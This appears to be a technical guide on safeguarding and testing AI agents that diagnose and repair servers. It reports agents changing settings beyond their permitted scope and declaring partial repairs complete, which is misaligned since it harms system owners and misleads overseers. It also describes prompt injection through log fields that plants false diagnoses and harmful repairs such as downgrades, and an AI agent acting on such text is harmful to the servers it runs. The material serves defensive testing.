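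The list of files doesn't cover the system journal, which a separate tool reads. Access to it depends on the server's own account, which Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL* calls `mcp`. RHEL Lightspeed suggests adding this account to certain groups if it needs to read logs. The account is also a useful second barrier, because Linux will still refuse most administrative commands from an ordinary account even if someone switches on the server's optional mode for making changes.

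The server is a Developer Preview, and Red Hat tells customers not to use such software in production. However, RHEL Lightspeed describes the read-only tools as safe for production systems. An organisation that needs support should follow the stricter advice.

An agent with read-only access can still recommend a repair that an attacker suggested, or leak data through another tool. An agent that reads public logs should therefore have no way to send data to arbitrary addresses.

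### Scripts that a second model checks

Fixed tools can't answer every question, so the server has an experimental mode in which the model writes its own scripts. RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution* explains how the server checks them. The agent submits a script with a description of what it does. A second model, the gatekeeper, checks whether the script matches its description, whether it is read-only if described that way, and whether it could do harm. If the script passes, the server issues a token. RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution* shows that the agent then supplies this token to run the script, which should prevent it from swapping in a different script after the check.

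The gatekeeper receives the script and its description but not the log, so planted text can reach the gatekeeper only through what the first model writes. But if the first model bases its script on a false diagnosis, the script and description will still match.

The gatekeeper also has a fixed policy that scripts may install software only from sources the administrator has already configured, and may not download anything else. This should block the addition of an untrusted software source, one of the three harmful repairs that Pasquini and colleagues planted. It might not block the second, a return to an old version with a known security hole, if a configured source still offers that version. The gatekeeper would have to judge whether to block the third, a weaker security setting. RHEL Lightspeed names three models it has tested as gatekeepers, but its table has question marks in place of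 their scores.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, avoids general scripts. Its *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes a replacement shell for which the company wrote its own limited version of each permitted command.

### Choosing from a fixed list of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, go further and don't let the model write commands at all. Their system helps security teams respond to alerts. The model can choose to block a network address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable an account, or run a prepared script. Ordinary software then does the rest:

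1. It checks that the action is on the list.
2. It checks each argument against a pattern. A network address, for instance, must have the right format.
3. It puts the arguments into a command that a person wrote in advance.
4. It scans the finished command for programs that are not allowed and for characters with a special meaning in the shell.
5. It waits for a person's approval if the operator has required it, and records the command, the model's reason and the result.

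In a live test, the researchers simulated three kinds of attack on a server. The model requested 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Requested action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | Block the attacker's address (36 times) | Correct |
| Opening a shell for an outsider | Stop a process (once) | Wrong text given as the process number, which the argument check would reject |
| Misusing a valid account | Block the attacker's address (4 times) | Never asked to disable the account |

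None of the actions ran, because the researchers had set all of them to require approval. They say the design kept both kinds of mistake contained, but for the misused account this means only that the wrong action was one of the permitted ones. If the system had run these actions automatically, the argument check would have let them through.

An argument can also have the right format but identify the wrong target. For example, the address of the shop's payment provider is valid, but if an attacker gets the model to block it, customers can't pay.

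*ROPE* (2026) addresses this by checking where a value came from. If a value appears only in untrusted text, the software won't use it for a protected argument. In the shop's log, the system could block the address that the server recorded as `client`, but not one that a visitor typed as their browser's name. The values must match exactly, so a trusted mention of `notevil.com` doesn't permit `evil.com`. The method works best when the software can separate an output's fields. Otherwise, it treats the whole output as untrusted.

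Knowing where a value came from isn't enough to tell whether acting on it is wise. For example, an attacker could send requests through a mobile network where thousands of customers share one address, and blocking that address would shut them all out.

A fixed list also limits what the agent can repair. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that installing updates or restoring old settings would require a longer list or a person. They also put a filter around the model, which raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

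### What a person needs to see before approving a command

Approval works best when the person already knows what should change. In a demonstration by Red Hat, users couldn't create files on a filesystem that still had 9.7 GB free. The agent ran `df -i` and found that the filesystem had run out of inodes, the records that Linux keeps for each file. The administrator asked the agent to raise the maximum share of space for inodes from 30% to 35%. When the approval window appeared, the administrator only had to check that the command made that change.

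A false diagnosis is harder to catch because the person sees an explanation and a repair that the attacker wrote to fit together. The attacker can also choose a repair that administrators often make, such as going back to an earlier version. Any correct details the agent adds make the explanation more convincing.

The original log entry may reveal more than the agent's summary. In one attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the entry contained a whole explanation of the fault and a recommended repair in place of a user name. A person who saw this entry would probably be suspicious, but they won't see it if the approval window contains only the agent's summary.

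*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes that software should describe an action from the system itself instead of from the model's summary. It covers agents that use web pages. Before the agent presses a button, the software reads from the page where the data will go, so a misleading label can't hide the destination. An approval request for a server could follow the same principle:

```
command:   sudo dnf downgrade shop-proxy
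machine:   web-02 (production)
change:    shop-proxy 4.2.1 -> 3.9.0, removes 2 security fixes
reason:    "version 4 rejects the current certificates" (agent's words)
evidence:  1 log entry, claim found in the field "user name"
undo:      sudo dnf upgrade shop-proxy
```

In this invented example, the agent supplies the command and the reason. The software gets the versions and security fixes from the package manager. It finds the evidence by searching the log for a passage that the agent must quote. If the search finds nothing, the software should note that in the request.

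The evidence line should make the person stop and test the claim another way. Here they could connect to the site with `curl -v` and see whether the server rejects the certificate. Anyone who can't judge the result should ask a colleague before approving.

People also pay less attention if they have to approve too much. RHEL Lightspeed advises against asking for approval of read-only scripts, to avoid "approval fatigue". This is sensible as long as the gatekeeper correctly identifies which scripts are read-only.

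### Isolation, backups and undo

Isolation limits what a command can reach while it runs. Red Hat's server can use `systemd-run`, a standard Linux tool, for this purpose, although RHEL Lightspeed calls its current isolation rudimentary. An administrator could run a diagnostic script like this:

```
sudo systemd-run --wait --pipe -p User=mcp -p ProtectSystem=strict \
  -p PrivateTmp=yes -p PrivateNetwork=yes /usr/local/bin/check-shop
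```

The script runs under the `mcp` account with almost all files read-only, a temporary directory of its own and no network connection. It can still print the contents of any file that `mcp` can read, and that output goes to the model. It may also be able to act through other programs on the same machine.

This kind of isolation suits diagnosis, but a repair has to change the real system. A team can first try the repair on a copy to check that the shop still works. This test may not show whether the shop is still secure, because an old version of the software with a security hole may pass every ordinary test.

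Backups can reverse a deletion if the agent's credentials don't let it delete the backups too. In the DataTalks.Club incident, one command removed both the database and its automatic backups. For smaller changes, `dnf history undo` can reverse a software update, and version control can restore an old settings file.

People can undo a harmful change only if they notice the damage, and a false diagnosis makes them less likely to notice. An attacker can cause errors by sending bad requests, then stop once the agent has made the harmful change, so that the change seems to have fixed the errors. Undoing it later won't recover leaked data or remove an intruder who has already got in.

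It therefore helps to keep a record that people can search afterwards. Koutidis and colleagues store every command with the model's reason for it, and Red Hat recommends making every action auditable. The record should also include the log entries that the agent relied on, so that staff who later find planted text can look up every change that depended on it.

### Comparing the defences

An agent that only diagnoses problems should start with read-only tools and a separate account. Both are easy to set up, and neither depends on the model's judgement. If the agent reads the logs of a public website, replacing visitors' text is worth the extra work. An agent that also makes repairs needs a fixed list of actions where possible, approval for anything else, and backups that it can't delete.

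| Defence | What it stops | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in place of visitors' text | Planted instructions and false diagnoses in known fields | Set-up for each release, lost clues | Missed fields, text from other sources |
| Markers around output | Some planted instructions | Almost none | Models that ignore or misread the markers |
| Training to rank sources | Many planted instructions | Only developers can do it, possibly less helpful answers | False diagnoses |
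| Read-only tools, separate account | Direct changes to the system | Less information, no repairs | Harmful advice, leaks through other tools |
| Gatekeeper model | Scripts that break the policy or don't match their description | Another model call for each script | Harmful scripts that look reasonable |
| Fixed list of actions | Commands that the attacker or model invents | Few kinds of repair | Wrong action or wrong target |
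| Human approval | Changes that the person recognises as wrong | Delay, fatigue | Plausible false diagnoses |
| Isolation | Changes and connections outside the permitted area | Set-up, some tools fail | Leaks through the output, repairs to the real system |
| Backups and undo | Permanent loss of data or settings | Storage, practice restores | Leaked data, damage that nobody notices |

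## Testing whether the assistant's advice can be relied on

Even with all of these defences in place, a team may not know how good the assistant's advice is on its own servers. To find out, the team needs a disposable copy of the system, with dummy passwords and no customer data, and some faults it has created itself so that it knows their causes.

### Building the test cases

Ten faults are enough to start with, preferably ones that have happened before. The team should check each one, because test cases are often flawed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened 542 cases from public collections of incidents and found only 348 usable. The most common problems were a system that already behaved abnormally before the fault (69 cases) and a fault that left no trace in the data (56). A team can catch both by checking that the copy works, that the fault produces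 the expected symptom and that the known repair removes it.

The copy should also include minor disturbances unrelated to the problem being tested, such as a program that crashes and recovers. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live systems, with and without such disturbances. The disturbances lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnoses, by 2 to 11 percentage points, because agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly.

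The team builds one base case for each fault, with a question, the system facts, current readings and complete command output. They then change one thing at a time, so that if the answer changes, there is one likely explanation.

| Change to the base case | Pass | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the system facts | The assistant asks for the missing fact or reads it | The model guesses |
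| Change the system between two questions, outside the conversation | The second answer uses a new reading | Readings don't expire, or the old value is still in the context |
| Print the same sizes in another unit | Same conclusion | The heading with the unit is missing, or the model ignores it |
| Cut the line that shows the cause | The assistant requests the missing lines or reports that it can't tell | Nothing marks the cut |
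| Plant an instruction to create an empty file | No request to create the file | Strangers' text reaches the model, which obeys it |
| Plant a false explanation, with the same file as the remedy | Same diagnosis, no request to create the file | Strangers' text reaches the model, which believes it |
| Remove the fault but keep the complaint | The assistant reports no fault and proposes no change | Old errors in the log, or no normal values for comparison |

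In the `shop-api` example, the program can't read its database settings. After the assistant's first answer, a tester could make the hidden change by correcting the settings file's permissions and stopping the database. The shop would still not work, but for a different reason, so an assistant that repeats its advice about permissions is relying on an old reading. The Concord test similarly changed files without telling the agent.

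The tester plants the text in a field that a visitor could fill. AIOpsShield's marker method can find such fields. The test needs both planted instructions and planted false explanations, because agents that resist the instructions may still accept the explanations. An answer that quotes the planted text as suspicious passes if the rest of the answer is right.

A pair passes only if both answers are right. Otherwise, an assistant that always reported no problems would get full marks on the healthy system.

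Healthy cases are easy to add because nobody has to create a fault. With 30 of them, including ten that match the faults, the plan has 100 cases, or 300 runs if the team repeats each case three times. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports average model costs of $0.81 to $6.27 per run. At those rates, 300 runs would cost about $240 to $1,900. Those runs were long repairs, so short diagnostic questions should cost less.

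### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

An assistant can reach the right diagnosis by guessing. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They created 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications on a real Kubernetes cluster, confirmed that each fault had taken effect, and saved what 12 diagnostic tools returned. An agent that calls a tool receives the saved response, so every agent investigates the same incident. The agent then has to name the faulty component and the type of fault.

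For each case, the researchers also listed the facts an agent must observe to justify the diagnosis, three on average. In one case, a currency service gets no traffic because it looks for programs with a label that none of them has. The agent must see that the service has no destinations ($M_1$). It must also see either the label the service requires ($M_2$) and the labels the programs actually have ($M_3$), or a settings file that contains both ($M_4$):

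$$M_1 \land [M_4 \lor (M_2 \land M_3)]$$

An agent that never looks at the programs' labels can still name the right fault, but its evidence is incomplete.

| Agent | Online Boutique: correct | Online Boutique: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, simple loop | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1, simple loop | 81% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
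| GLM-5.1 in Codex | 86% | 83% | 67% | 81% |

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on Online Boutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket. These made up more than 40% of its correct diagnoses. Wang and colleagues checked 100 such runs from three models by hand. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous observations. In the other five, the agent had good evidence that was missing from the researchers' list.

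The agents chose from a list of possible components and faults, which makes a lucky guess easier than on a real server. The models are also fairly old. But the two GLM-5.1 rows show that the software around a model can greatly change how thoroughly it investigates. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found a similar gap in 5,000 runs, where agents often located the fault without working out how it had spread.

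A small team can copy this method by listing two to four necessary facts for each fault. The team should look for these facts in the record of commands and outputs, not in the assistant's account, and accept any command that reveals them. If the assistant only suggests commands, the tester runs them and pastes back the results.

An assistant that scores well on its answer but poorly on the completeness of its evidence may need an instruction to confirm the cause, or a tool that can do so. If it had complete evidence and still answered wrongly, the model misinterpreted what it read, and giving it more command output probably won't help.

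A successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was right either. Clark and colleagues found that agents still repaired 22% to 62% of problems after a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent and conditions. In ITBench, an older benchmark, a loop that only restarted programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. The tester should therefore check the defect itself and restart the service before counting a repair as a success.

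### How the best current agents do

Agents do best at diagnosing a known fault from recorded data. Bi and colleagues tested this kind of diagnosis on 90 of their usable cases. Every case contained a fault, and the agent was given the period in which it occurred. With the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, simple set-ups named a true cause first in 74% to 87% of cases. With three mid-range models, set-ups that let the model choose what to examine did so in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for published agents, most of which prescribe part of the investigation.

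Scores are lower when an agent has to name every cause and nothing else. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* tests this on recorded Kubernetes incidents. An answer that misses any true cause scores zero, and wrong additions lower the score, according to a post on Hugging Face. The top score in late November 2026 was 56.2%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 47% in May. Longer investigations don't necessarily help. In the May results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%.

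Incident-Arena tests agents on 20 tasks that involve repairing live applications. A repair passes only if the service recovers under continuing traffic, the fix lasts, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, the pass rates were 59% for Astra, 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1.

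Many failures came after the agent had found the right repair. Across ten models and 3,000 runs, agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog or damaged records still affected the service. Others kept adjusting settings and undid their own repair. In 448 runs, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs and declared the repair complete in 549 of those.

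*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in continuous operation, with about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and no agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main runs. The scores from this stress test don't predict ordinary performance, because the models were inexpensive and each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes whether or not the agent had repaired it. The comparison with running no agent is more useful. Depending on the agent and model, the volume of failed or slow requests ranged from 77% to 151% of the level with no agent, so some agents made the service worse.

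Most of these benchmarks don't test assistants on healthy systems. Fu and colleagues compared 13 operations benchmarks, including their own. Only one fully included cases where the right response is to change nothing, and one other did so in part. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap for computer networks with 72 tickets that report faults in healthy networks. Claude Code diagnosed a nonexistent fault in 11% of the runs it answered, and a specialised agent called SADE did so in 24%. Rewording the tickets changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points, and vague reports were the hardest to handle. A team should therefore word the tickets in its healthy cases as its users would.

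None of these benchmarks isolates the effects of stale readings, altered units or planted text, and none measures what a person does with a suggested command. Most use Kubernetes applications, so their scores may not apply to a single Linux server. The benchmarks can help a team choose which models to try, but they can't replace a test on the team's own system.

### How much a clean result proves

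Suppose the assistant raises no false alarm in 30 healthy cases. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. A two-sided 95% exact interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Independent cases without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
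|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% |
| 30 | 11.6% |
| 160 | 2.3% |
| 368 | 1.0% |

Testing ten faults can therefore reveal a common weakness but can't show that a failure is rare. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of real questions, which hand-picked faults are not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

As with LogJack's 160 trials, repeated runs of one case add less information than new cases, because they tend to give the same result. With $m$ cases, $k$ runs of each and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same case, the number of independent cases is roughly

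$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Ten faults with three runs each count as 30 independent cases if the runs for each fault are unrelated, and as 10 if they always agree. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as 15, and even if the assistant passed every run, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%.

A simple solution is to count a case as failed if any of its runs fails, and to use the number of cases as $n$. The repeats are still worthwhile because they reveal answers that are right only some of the time. Fu and colleagues base their intervals on tasks instead of runs. They made 480 runs at each of five reasoning settings, and runs at the highest setting passed 4.6 percentage points more often than runs at the lowest. But with only 20 tasks, the interval for that difference is −4.8 to +13.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

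False alarms need their own count because healthy systems are much more common than broken ones. If a share $\pi$ of complaints involves a real fault, the assistant detects a share $s$ of those faults, and it raises false alarms in a share $f$ of healthy cases, then the share of its fault reports that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 5% of complaints involve a real fault and the assistant detects 90% of them. At the 11% false alarm rate from FaulT-Bench, only 30% of the faults it reports would be real. At the 24% rate, also from FaulT-Bench, only 16% would be. The same assistant would score 90% on a test made up entirely of real faults.

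### Deciding what the assistant may do

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI in network and IT operations, define each level of permission $k$ by three things:

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}, \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}, \mathcal{G}_k)$$

These are the tools that read, the tools that change something, and the checks the agent can't bypass. In the survey, the evidence is fairly strong for read-only help and much thinner for agents that make changes. The conditions below follow the same approach, but they are a judgement rather than an established standard.

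| Permission | Test results that support it | Safeguards to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Explain only | Mostly correct base cases, and the assistant reports missing facts | Quoted output beside each claim |
| Suggest commands | Commands suit the machine, with no harmful suggestion in any case | A user who can judge the command |
| Run read-only commands | Mostly complete evidence, and planted text causes no unexpected requests | Separate account, fixed tools, no way to send data out |
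| Make changes | The particular repair works, lasts after a restart and changes nothing else | Approval, fixed list of actions, backups the agent can't delete |

The levels aren't strictly ordered by danger, because a beginner who runs a suggested `rm` can do far more damage than an agent that can only run `df`. If an assistant diagnoses well but suggests risky repairs, the team could let it read the system and leave repairs to an administrator.

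An agent should get permission to make changes for one kind of repair at a time, because success at restarting a web server is little evidence that it can resize a database. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a valid repair either. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

The team should also consider how often the agent would act and how much harm a mistake would do. If it restarts a service 20 times a month, and 30 independent tests of that repair produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate still allows about two bad restarts a month. That may be acceptable if each causes a minute of downtime. For deleting data, even a 1% failure rate is too high, and ruling out a higher rate would take 368 different cases without a failure. A small team can't run enough tests to justify unsupervised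 deletion, so it should keep the approval step however good the results look.

### When to test again

A new model needs the full test, even if its general scores are higher. In SRE-Marathon, Codex running Kimi K2.5 left the service 32% worse than it would have been with no agent, while Codex running GPT-5.6 Luna left it 14% better. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. New instructions also need the full test. When Wang and colleagues gave agents written troubleshooting procedures, the share of correct diagnoses on Online Boutique rose from 76% to 82% with DeepSeek V4 Flash but fell from 70% to 63% with Qwen3.5-27B.

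Smaller changes need only part of the test:

- **New log format:** the cases with cut output, altered units and planted text, because a new format can break the rules that shorten and label the output.
- **New tool:** the planted text and healthy cases, plus a check of what the tool's credentials can change.
- **New kind of machine:** the base cases, with and without system facts.

If the provider can update a hosted model without notice, running a few test cases every week can reveal a sudden change. When the assistant makes a mistake in real use, the team should recreate it on the copy and add it to the set. The team should set some cases aside while adjusting the prompts and tools, because repeatedly adjusting to the same cases can raise the score without improving the advice.
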